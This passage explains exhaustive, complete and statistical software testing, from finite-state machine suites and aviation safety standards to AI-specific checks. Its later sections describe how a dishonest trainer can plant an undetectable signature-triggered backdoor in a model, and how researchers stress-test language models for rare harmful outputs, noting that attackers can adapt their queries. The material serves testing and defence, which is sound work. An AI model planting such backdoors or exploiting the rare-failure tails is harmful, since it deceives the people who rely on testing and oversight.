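The number of inputs still grows quickly, and most ways to fill in the data are useless. In a binary tree with 12 nodes, each node can link to one node on its left and one on its right. A program stores these 24 links and a pointer to the top node, and each of the 25 entries can refer to any of the 12 nodes or to nothing. That gives 13^25, or about 7 × 10^27, ways to fill them in, but only 208,012 differently shaped trees exist.

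Korat, a tool that Chandrasekhar Boyapati, Sarfraz Khurshid and Darko Marinov presented in 2002, finds the valid structures without going through all the others. The tester supplies a short program that checks whether a structure is valid. Korat records which entries this checker reads before it rejects a structure. For example, if the top node's left link points back to that node, the checker can reject the structure after reading two entries. Every other structure with those two values is also invalid, so Korat skips all 13^23 of them. It also skips duplicates that differ only in how the nodes are named.

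In 2004 Kevin Sullivan and colleagues tried the method on a larger program, Galileo, which uses a diagram of how a system's parts depend on each other to calculate how likely the system is to fail. They already had an oracle and a formal specification of the diagrams. A generator couldn't produce diagrams of a useful size directly from the specification, so they split the specification in two, generated simplified diagrams from one part, and filled in the remaining details with a separate program. The resulting tests revealed faults in Galileo, the specification and the oracle. This is good evidence that small inputs can find faults in complicated software, though it doesn't show how many faults can be found only with larger inputs.

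Testing every input up to a size limit can miss a fault if the program behaves differently just above the limit. Suppose a table has room for 12 entries and moves its contents to a larger one when the 13th arrives. A test of every table with up to 12 entries never runs the code that moves them. Measuring statement coverage as well would show that this code had not run, and the tester could then raise the limit to 13.

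### Complete suites for machines with few states

A program with stored state can receive input sequences of any length, so its tests need a different kind of limit. Such a program is usually modeled as a finite-state machine, whose current state and next input determine its output and next state. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain why no finite set of tests can be complete for every possible implementation. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine could behave correctly for N inputs and fail on the next one.

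Testers therefore assume that the implementation belongs to a particular set of machines, called the *fault domain*. This is most commonly the set of all machines with at most m states. A test suite is *m-complete* if every machine in that set that passes it behaves exactly as the specification requires. Passing such a suite proves as much as testing every sequence of inputs, provided that the implementation does have at most m states.

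One of Vaandrager and Melse's examples is a turnstile. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. In the method that Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently, the tester brings the turnstile into each known state, applies every sequence of inputs up to a certain length, and then finds out which state it has reached. A push is enough for that last step, because the bar turns only if the turnstile is unlocked. If the implementation has at most two states, three tests suffice:

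- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

Each test starts from a freshly reset turnstile. If the implementation may have k extra states, the number of tests rises to 3 × 2^k. One hidden yes/no variable can double the states from two to four, which requires 12 tests. Ten such variables can produce 2,048 states, which would require about 10^616 tests. Vaandrager and Melse note that testers who can't see inside a system seldom have a sensible way to keep m small.

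They instead assume that every state in the implementation lies within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach, and they prove that several existing methods, including Vasilevskii and Chow's, also produce complete suites under this assumption. For the turnstile with k = 10, the method produces 3,072 tests. The older theory guaranteed that these tests were complete only for machines with up to 12 states. The new result also covers machines with as many as 3,071 states, if every state is within ten inputs of one the tester knows how to reach. Three other well-known methods don't always give this stronger guarantee.

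The tests would still miss a turnstile that lets people through free on every 20th consecutive push, because reaching the faulty state takes 19 pushes. Gaudel and Le Gall point out more generally that every testing method has to assume something about the system, since an erratic or "diabolic" system may pass all the tests and fail later.

Researchers in this field use "exhaustive" differently. In *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2021) explain that a test suite is exhaustive if every incorrect implementation fails at least one of its tests. Such a suite may contain only a tiny fraction of the possible input sequences, and the guarantee covers only implementations within the fault domain.

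Huang and Peleska reduce the number of tests by checking only selected requirements and accepting harmless deviations. For example, a train's speed monitor should apply the service brakes if the train goes too fast. Applying the emergency brakes instead would be less comfortable but still safe, while releasing the brakes would be unsafe. In their experiments, suites for selected requirements took 20 to 60 percent less effort than suites for the full behaviour. These savings matter when testing finished equipment, because such tests often run in real time and a faster processor doesn't shorten them.

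When a system's inputs are numbers rather than a few buttons, earlier work by the same group divides the states and inputs into equivalence classes and treats the result as a small machine. The guarantee also holds for the original system if the implementation belongs to the assumed fault domain. This gives testers a stated assumption and a proof that the classes are sufficient, which ordinary equivalence-class testing lacks.

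### What safety standards ask for

Zhu and colleagues wrote in 1997 that few development standards required or even recommended coverage criteria. Such criteria are now central to the main safety standards, which set stricter requirements when a failure could do more harm.

DO-178C, the main guidance for software on civil aircraft, has five levels, from A (software whose failure could cause a crash) to E (software with no effect on safety). According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, level E requires no testing, level D requires tests based on the software's requirements, and levels A to C also require tests with abnormal inputs. Developers choose equivalence classes and boundary values for numerical inputs, including invalid ones.

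IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as emergency shutdowns in factories, and has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Both standards grade techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended", and developers must justify omitting a highly recommended one. The table shows where each standard is strictest.

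| Criterion | DO-178C (2011): required | IEC 61508 (2010): highly recommended | ISO 26262 (2018): highly recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement | Levels A, B and C | SIL 2 to 4 | ASIL A and B |
| Every decision or branch | Levels A and B | SIL 3 and 4 | ASIL B to D |
| MC/DC | Level A | SIL 4 | ASIL D |

Statement coverage is less strongly recommended at ASIL C and D because tests that cover every branch also run every reachable statement. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, a general standard for test techniques (second edition, 2021), has no such levels. It defines the techniques and how to measure their coverage, and its users choose which to apply.

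The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US aviation regulator's engineers, notes that under DO-178C every test used for structural coverage must be traceable to a requirement. Developers therefore can't reach the required coverage by writing tests just to run particular lines. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, developers have to explain why that code is there. Tracing tests to requirements also partly makes up for the inability of structural criteria to detect missing code. For example, a requirement about the year 2100 would lead to a test even if the code had no branch for that year.

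### Whether the standards credit an exhaustive test

None of these four standards requires developers to test every input to a component, even when there are few enough to do so. DO-178C does give credit for it. The FAA's guide shows that the standard has a separate section on "Exhaustive Input Testing" among its alternative methods, unchanged from the previous edition of 1992. The method is meant for software so simple and isolated that developers can define all its valid inputs and outputs. They must show by analysis that nothing else can influence the software, and they must justify the test cases before running them. The exhaustive test can then replace another verification activity.

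These demands closely match the conditions for a conclusive exhaustive test, since they require a complete list of inputs and rule out hidden state. They also make the method less attractive, even though it takes little computing time. Developers have to agree on an alternative method with the authority case by case. The FAA says they may present their reasons as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links the evidence to the safety claims, but that its engineers will generally need specialists to evaluate one. A developer with a small component may find it easier to follow the standard procedure, even if that leaves most inputs untested.

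RTCA's DO-178C also contains a version of Dijkstra's remark: "Testing, in general, cannot show the absence of errors." The words "in general" allow for the exception described in the section on exhaustive input testing.

The FAA comes closer to requiring completeness, but on a smaller scale. A note in DO-178B suggested that developers could use MC/DC to select a complete set of tests for the logic in their requirements, but DO-178C dropped it. Under the FAA's guide, engineers need to establish that the tests cover all logic conditions and all combinations of them, unless the developer justifies another approach. For "(A or B) and C" that means eight tests, including the one that exposes the exclusive-or. The guide is not policy, so a developer could still argue for fewer.

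IEC 61508's overview of techniques lists several degrees of thoroughness for testing the interfaces between components. One is exhaustive testing, which tries every combination of values for all variables, but the standard notes that this is feasible only for small interfaces. ISO 26262 doesn't include exhaustive testing among its methods for choosing unit tests, but it lets developers use other methods if they give a rationale.

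ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 defines "all combinations testing", which covers every combination of the values the tester has chosen for each parameter. This is exhaustive only if the tester has chosen every possible value of each parameter. With three sample values for each of four parameters, "all combinations" means 81 tests, even if each parameter can take a million values.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has accepted exhaustive testing as sufficient grounds to set aside one kind of failure in nuclear plants. The plants have several copies of their safety equipment so that one can fail without causing an accident, but if all the copies run the same software, one fault could disable them together. To qualify, a system must be simple enough for testers to try every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of device states, and to verify all the outputs. The commission has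 also accepted diversity, which means using equipment of different designs, as sufficient grounds.

Taken literally, this test is impossible to complete on a device with memory, because input sequences can be any length. A tester who can set and read the device's whole stored state doesn't need to try every sequence. For the door lock that counts wrong attempts, 40,000 tests cover every code with every count. If the tester checks both the lock's response and the new count each time, the results are enough to work out what the lock will do in any sequence of attempts, however long.

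## What a sample of the inputs can show

Testers can use coverage criteria to select tests by the structure of the code or its inputs. They can also pick inputs at random, in the same proportions as users will supply them. Random tests may miss a fault that a boundary value would have caught, but if they all pass, testers can calculate an upper limit on how often the system fails.

### The bound from tests without a failure

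Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses. If a tester draws n inputs independently, the system passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n. To state a limit with confidence c, the tester finds the failure rate at which n passes in a row would have a probability of only 1 − c:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − c, so p ≈ −ln(1 − c) / n

To support a failure rate below one in a million at 99 percent confidence, a tester needs about 4.61 million passes, because −ln(0.01) is about 4.61. Ashmore takes the 4.61 million figure from a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. At 95 percent confidence, 3 million passes are enough.

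The 99 percent means that a system with a failure rate of one in a million or more would pass all the tests at most 1 percent of the time. The chance that this particular system is good enough can differ from 99 percent, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the tests.

Even a rough limit can change what engineers improve first. In an example from Ashmore, a system fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails once in 100,000 uses and the backup once in 100. Engineers sometimes assign software an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10^-31, which makes C look like the only weak point. If they can justify only a rate of one in 100 for the program, the program and backup fail together once in 10,000 uses. That is ten times as often as C, so they should work on that pair first.

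The bound holds only under certain assumptions, one of which is that the test inputs follow the pattern of real use. A tester who drew dates only from 2007 would have missed the Zune's freeze, which did not occur on any date in that year. Ashmore suggests estimating the pattern from discussions with stakeholders and data on systems in service, and testing under several patterns if the right one is uncertain.

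The tests must also be independent. The date table with the wrong entry for 2017 gives 365 wrong dates in a domain of 51 years. A tester who picks one year at random and tries every day in it misses the fault 50 times out of 51. If the tester instead picks 365 dates independently and at random from all 51 years, the chance of missing it is less than one in 1,000.

Finally, the oracle must judge the outputs correctly. If it recognises only half of the failures, the true limit is twice the calculated one. If programmers fix a fault after a failed test, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier tests were run on a different program.

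### Sampling without repetition

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the domain. If the tester can list all N inputs in the domain, it is better to sample without repetition, because N random draws with repetition leave about 37 percent of them untested.

If exactly one of N possible inputs fails, n different random tests miss it with probability 1 − n/N. Testing half the inputs therefore misses the failure half the time. If k inputs fail, the probability of missing them all is roughly (1 − n/N)^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows.

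| Share of the domain tested | Chance of missing 1 failing input | Chance of missing all of 13 | Chance of missing all of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 88% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 90% | 25% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The middle column applies to the Zune, whose date routine fails on 13 of 18,628 days. The table's figures assume that the tester leaves inputs out at random, which was not true of the list that omitted the last day of every leap year.

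Once n of the N possible inputs have passed, at most N − n can fail. This limit is certain, so it needs no confidence level. If users supply every input equally often, the failure rate is at most 1 − n/N. Testing all but one of the 4.3 billion 32-bit patterns would then limit failures to an average of at most one in 4.3 billion uses. But users seldom supply inputs equally often. If the untested pattern represents the number 1, which the faulty `ceil` function got wrong, the program may fail many times a day.

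Whether a nearly complete test is good enough depends on the kind of failure the tester is worried about. An accidental fault, such as a wrong comparison or a missing case, often affects many inputs, so a small sample will probably include one of them. A few undiscovered failures also matter little if each one does little harm. A single failing input matters much more if one failure would be catastrophic or if someone is looking for it.

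Suppose the manufacturer of the four-digit door lock has left in a secret second code that also opens it. A tester who tries half of the codes has an even chance of missing it. The lock fails at a rate of one in 10,000 when a person types at random, but it fails every time for a burglar who has learned the secret code. So a limit on the failure rate in ordinary use doesn't protect against an adversary who chooses the input.

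### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety requirements are so strict that random testing cannot show that a system meets them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the limit would take 4.6 times as long, with no failures during the test.

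Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding the wait. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults, and then extend the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

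The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would again require the same impossible test.

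Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure falls to 1.32 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because engineers don't usually classify them as real-time systems.

A small input domain is another exception. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about 3 in 10^15 of them to meet the requirement. Showing this with 99 percent confidence takes about 1.7 × 10^15 random tests, all of them passing, or 52 years at a million tests a second. A component with 32 bits of input and no stored state has only 4.3 billion possible inputs, so testing them all at the same speed takes 1.2 hours and leaves no failures undetected. For a component with N possible inputs, exhaustive testing takes fewer tests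 than random sampling at 99 percent confidence whenever the required failure rate is below 4.6/N. Flight controllers usually depend on stored state and timing, so exhaustive testing helps with some of their components but rarely with the whole controller.

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that engineers don't have to rely on tests alone. If a proof and a careful review have made them 90 percent sure that a program has no faults, there is still a 10 percent chance that it does. In the worst case, a faulty program has a failure rate of about 1/n, low enough to give it a fair chance of passing n tests. After 4.61 million passes, the probability that the next use fails is then at most about 9 in a billion. If the engineers were only 50 percent sure at the start, that bound is about 60 in a billion. The prior evidence helps a great deal, but not enough for the flight controller, which handles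 360,000 inputs in ten hours. Its probability of failing during a mission could still be 0.3 percent, 3 million times the permitted level.

Engineers can also add a second, much simpler program that can make the system safe by itself. If the main program fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the simple program contains any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 10 million. This calculation assumes that the main program's failures are unrelated to whether the simple one has a fault, but not that two faulty programs fail independently. Passing an exhaustive test would be strong evidence that the simple program has no faults. Ladkin (2005), who cites Butler and Finelli, recommends the more modest course of giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

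### Hidden triggers in learned models

Like the door lock with its secret code, a machine learning model can have a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes it give an answer the attacker chose. A company that pays someone else to train a model may receive one that performs well in every test but has a backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that testing can't reliably reveal a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If an input contains a valid signature, the altered model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Valid signatures are so rare that random tests will practically never include one, and a deliberate search won't help because finding a trigger would mean forging a signature.

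This method can hide a backdoor in any model from a tester who can only run the model. For certain learning methods that use randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with its random numbers. Both results depend on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. They show what a dishonest trainer could do, but not that anyone has done it or that honest training produces such triggers.

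A backdoor of this kind needs inputs long enough to contain a signature that nobody can guess. A tester with a correct oracle could find one in a component with 32 bits of input by trying all 4.3 billion possibilities. In a domain of that size, the last untested inputs are worth testing if the tester doesn't trust the supplier.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Accidental failures of language models can also be too rare for ordinary tests to find. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate, a formula that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to repeated runs of the same prompts. A model that passes 4.61 million tests could still fail 1,000 times in a billion queries. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with a billion users, even a failure rate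 of one in a billion can produce many failures.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from fewer runs. Many use *importance sampling*, in which the tester chooses inputs in a way that makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose each failing input becomes 10,000 times as likely to be chosen. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, the tester divides the observed rate of 1 percent by 10,000 and gets an estimate of one in a million.

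To measure how well such methods work, researchers need cases where they know the answer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random sequences of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, to three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. To find the true probabilities, they ran 2^32 samples, about 4.3 billion, and they selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to roughly 65,536 runs.

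On the four-layer model, the best importance sampling method was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, judging by its average squared error on a logarithmic scale. Guessing the same number for every token was wrong by a factor of about 14. Both figures understate the error to expect in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would normally know.

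Importance sampling also has to find at least one failing input, or its estimate is zero, so it would miss a backdoor that responds only to a signature. Wu and Hilton tried to avoid searching for failing inputs by recording the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splitting each record into two parts, and combining every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which wasn't accurate enough, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 9.

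Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models with a method that approaches the rare event in stages. For example, if one in ten of the cases that reach each stage passes it, one in a million passes all six stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted about the same, the new method did better than recombining records on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombining records did better because it tends to estimate too high, a bias that a developer who fears a catastrophe might prefer.

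The "true" values in these experiments are themselves estimates from 2^32 samples. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in that many samples, so its estimate has a standard error of about 48 percent of its value. Parulekar and Liu also say that nobody has tested their method on models of modern size, and that it can't certify a model as safe.

Other work from 2026 studies complete answers, which a model generates partly at random. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* adapts methods from statistical physics to estimate the probability of unusual texts. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers to a given query more common, then correct for this change, as in importance sampling.

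Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the changes that safety training made to a model's token probabilities to make failures more common. They measure the failure rate of the altered model and extrapolate back to the model as released. With at most about 1,000 labelled runs and a less demanding unlabelled scan, they estimate failure rates down to about one in 100,000 for versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They pause it partway through its answers, use its internal activity to judge which unfinished answers are most likely to end in a failure, and spend more of their runs continuing those.

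A developer also needs to know how much riskier the riskiest query will be among 100,000 queries than among the few hundred in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each test query produces a harmful answer and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest score should rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the riskiest of 1,000 does so ten times in a million, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 is about 340 times in a million.

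This method was tested on four Claude models with requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

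Jones and colleagues assume that later queries resemble the test queries, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. An attacker who learns which requests come closest to working can send more like them, so the riskiest queries may appear much sooner than the straight line predicts.

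## Which finite checks can be made on AI systems

Language models read text as tokens, often from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5 one-token prompts, 10^10 two-token prompts and 10^50 ten-token prompts, which are about seven English words long. At 100 prompts a second, a tester can run every one-token prompt in 17 minutes and every two-token prompt in a little over three years, but running every ten-token prompt would take 3 × 10^40 years. Typed text produces somewhat fewer token sequences, because the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, normally produces only one of the sequences that spell the same words. There are still far too many ten-token prompts to test them all.

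Some parts of AI systems have few enough possibilities to test them all, although nobody can test every open-ended conversation. A tester can try every token in the vocabulary, every version of a fixed template, every input to some small models, and every listed file or network connection that an agent might use.

### Every token in the vocabulary

Developers usually build the tokenizer from a smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the model. A token can therefore enter the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in training, so the model learns little about it. Such a *glitch token* can make the model misread a prompt. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", but describes a game about building forts when the name is written without the space and becomes a single glitch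 token.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, look for under-trained tokens in two steps. They first rank the vocabulary by signs of poor training in the weights, such as an input vector close to zero. They then put each of the most suspicious 2 percent into prompts that would make the model repeat a normal token. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent.

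To see what this shortcut missed, they also ran the second step on 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, an open model. They found 191 under-trained tokens, and 175 of these (92 percent) were in the top 993 (2 percent of the tokens tested). The shortcut therefore makes sense for researchers comparing dozens of models. A company that ships one model can reasonably test the other 48,582 tokens too, and would otherwise miss 16 under-trained ones.

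Even Land and Bartolo's longer list left out tokens that stand for only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from any text. Leaving out an unreachable token is safe only while it stays unreachable. Google's Gemma models had tokens for HTML tags that the tokenizer failed to use, and the Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. After the fix, users could trigger these tokens, so they became part of the input domain.

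Testers also have to repeat the check for each model, even if two models share a vocabulary. GPT-J and the medium-sized GPT-2 use the same tokenizer, but the check confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J and only 49 in GPT-2.

Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten models, with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. Each model had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, for a total of about 5.5 million runs. Between 11.86 and 19.50 percent of each vocabulary failed at least one task, whereas Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 percent as under-trained. Part of the difference comes from how the studies defined failure. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, and 15 to 29 percent of the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues found failed only the counting task. Anyone who quotes a share of "bad" tokens therefore has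 to say what the tokens failed to do.

A one-token test can indicate where longer prompts will go wrong, although it doesn't cover them. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and used them in three more realistic tasks, including copying a text exactly and completing a name in program code. For 70.7 percent of the tokens, the model failed at least one task. The team's repair, which replaces a glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same text, fixed 85 percent of the glitch tokens. Developers have to rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the model's weights, which took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors.

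Someone who has the weights can also scan a vocabulary without running the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a scan that flagged about 6,000 of the 151,936 tokens in a small Qwen model, but these are only candidate glitch tokens. In a Gemma model, the lowest-scoring tokens were mostly single characters and control characters, which the paper describes as redundant entries rather than glitch tokens in the usual sense.

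### Every version of a template

Many products insert a user's data into a fixed template and send the result to a model. If each field in the template accepts only values from a list, a tester can generate every prompt the product can send.

Researchers use templates like this to look for discrimination. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) combines 12 profiles in each of three fields (hiring, consumer lending and emergency medicine) with 40 name pairs, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. This gives 480 prompts per field. Running them all is exhaustive for those profiles and names, but real applicants and patients have many others.

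*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises the result: none of the 36 preplanned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the choice between rating and ranking applicants had effects about as large as the demographic ones. It also describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and several cues to signal the same group. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Millions of prompts can't reveal the effect of a cue that the auditors left out, just as running the Zune on thousands of ordinary days couldn't expose its fault.

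Companies can also use templates to limit what a system will answer. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about business data from a pool of a few thousand templates. The system detects when a question fits none of them, rather than forcing it into the nearest one. One template is for questions about a city's traffic in a given quarter. With five measures of traffic, 200 cities and 12 quarters, it would have 12,000 versions, and a direct query to the database could supply the expected answer to each. The step that matches a user's own wording to a template still has unlimited inputs. A tester can therefore show that every listed question gets the right number, but not that the system always matches a user's wording to the question they meant.

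### A form with 64,000 versions

Suppose a public office uses a language model to decide who qualifies for a benefit. Applicants fill in a form by answering eight yes/no questions and selecting one of five age bands and one of 50 regions. The office inserts their answers into a fixed prompt, so there are 2^8 × 5 × 50 = 64,000 possible prompts.

If the office's rules are exact, a programmer can write them as a short program and use it as the oracle. The office might then do better to let that program make the decisions and have the model explain them in plain language. If the rules leave room for judgement, the tester can still compare answers with one another. For example, the 64,000 prompts can be divided into 1,280 groups of 50, where the prompts in each group differ only in region. If region should make no difference, any group with mixed decisions contains at least one mistake.

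A small change to the prompt can make the test much larger. If the office includes today's date in the prompt, there are 23 million possible prompts for each year of use. Adding a comment box that holds ten tokens multiplies the number of possible prompts by 10^50 and makes an exhaustive test impossible.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Language models usually don't give the same answer every time, so running each prompt once isn't enough. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the wrong decision has a probability of 10 percent, a single run misses the problem nine times out of ten.

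Developers can set the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to 0 so that the software always picks the most likely token. Tang and colleagues did so, fixed the random seed as well, and described their results as fully reproducible. These settings may not be enough on a shared server. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

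The differences begin with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together as a *batch*, and the order of the additions can depend on the size of the batch. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that answers differ mainly because the load on the server, and therefore the batch size, changes. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

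Other people's requests are therefore part of the input, and a tester can't list them. The lab rewrote three operations so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, though the model ran more slowly. An office that runs its own model could do the same and test each form once, but one that rents a model has to repeat each prompt unless the provider guarantees repeatable answers.

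AI judges can also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which presents a Tamil language model, the model Kimi K3 graded the same replies to 100 test items four times at temperature 0. It accepted 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. In the last three passes alone, it changed its verdict on 18 items. A tester who uses such a judge as the oracle can't tell from one pass whether a failure is the system's error or the judge's.

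### The price of repeated runs

Suppose the tester runs each of the 64,000 prompts 20 times, and each run uses 500 tokens for the prompt and answer together. That makes 1.28 million runs and 640 million tokens. Providers charge by the token, and prices vary widely between models. At $1 per million tokens the test costs $640, and at $10 it costs $6,400.

If a prompt passes all 20 runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the limit on the failure rate gets stricter.

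| Runs per prompt, all passing | Highest failure rate still plausible | Tokens for all 64,000 prompts | Cost at $1 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 32 million | $32 |
| 20 | 14% | 640 million | $640 |
| 299 | 1% | 9.6 billion | $9,600 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 96 billion | $96,000 |

These limits apply to each prompt separately. If all 1.28 million runs pass, the average failure rate over the 64,000 forms is at most about 2.3 in a million at the same confidence. One form could still fail 14 percent of the time without raising the average above that limit, which matters a great deal to the people whose circumstances produce that form.

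A tester may be able to avoid most of these runs by reading the model's probabilities. If the model has to begin its answer with yes or no, and the provider reveals the probability of each token, one run shows how likely the wrong decision is. Land and Bartolo measured tokens in a similar way. This brings the cost for the form back to $32 and gives an estimate for each prompt instead of an upper limit. The method doesn't cover mistakes later in the answer or work for models that write out their reasoning before they decide.

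### Models that take only a few numbers

Small models can have few enough inputs to test them all, as with the transformers that Gross and colleagues ran on every sequence of four numbers. Engineers can also reduce the inputs on purpose. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for collision-avoidance networks similar to those of ACAS Xu. Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds each input to the nearest of a few fixed values:

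32 distances × 41 angles × 41 angles × 4 speeds × 4 speeds = 860,672 inputs

The larger network ran on all of these inputs in 0.866 seconds on one processor core. An existing verification tool took 171 seconds on several cores to check a single safety property of that network.

The engineers can use the same list of answers to check any number of properties. Jia and Rinard used it to compare the network with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the network recommended a different action for 1.46 percent of the inputs, or about 12,600. The test gives the engineers a complete list of those differences to review, but it can't determine whether they are acceptable.

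This approach changes the product, because the system now rounds a speed of 124 to 100 before passing it to the network. The test shows what the network advises at 100, and engineers need separate evidence that this advice is safe at 124. Each test also covers only one decision, but a collision can result from a series of decisions. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines how aircraft move under successive decisions by networks with rounded inputs, and finds an early prototype unsafe.

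Decision trees and written rules allow a similar reduction without rounding. If a tree compares a person's age only with 25, 40 and 65, it treats everyone aged 26 to 40 alike, and four test ages cover every age. Testers who use equivalence classes normally have to assume that the program treats all members of a class alike, but here they can confirm this from the model's thresholds. A model with ten inputs and nine thresholds for each has 10^10 cases, and one core running a million cases per second can test them all in under three hours.

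### What an agent can reach

An agent can receive far more prompts than anyone could test, but testers can check its permissions separately. If the operating system blocks the agent's account from deleting a file, no prompt can make the agent delete it through that account.

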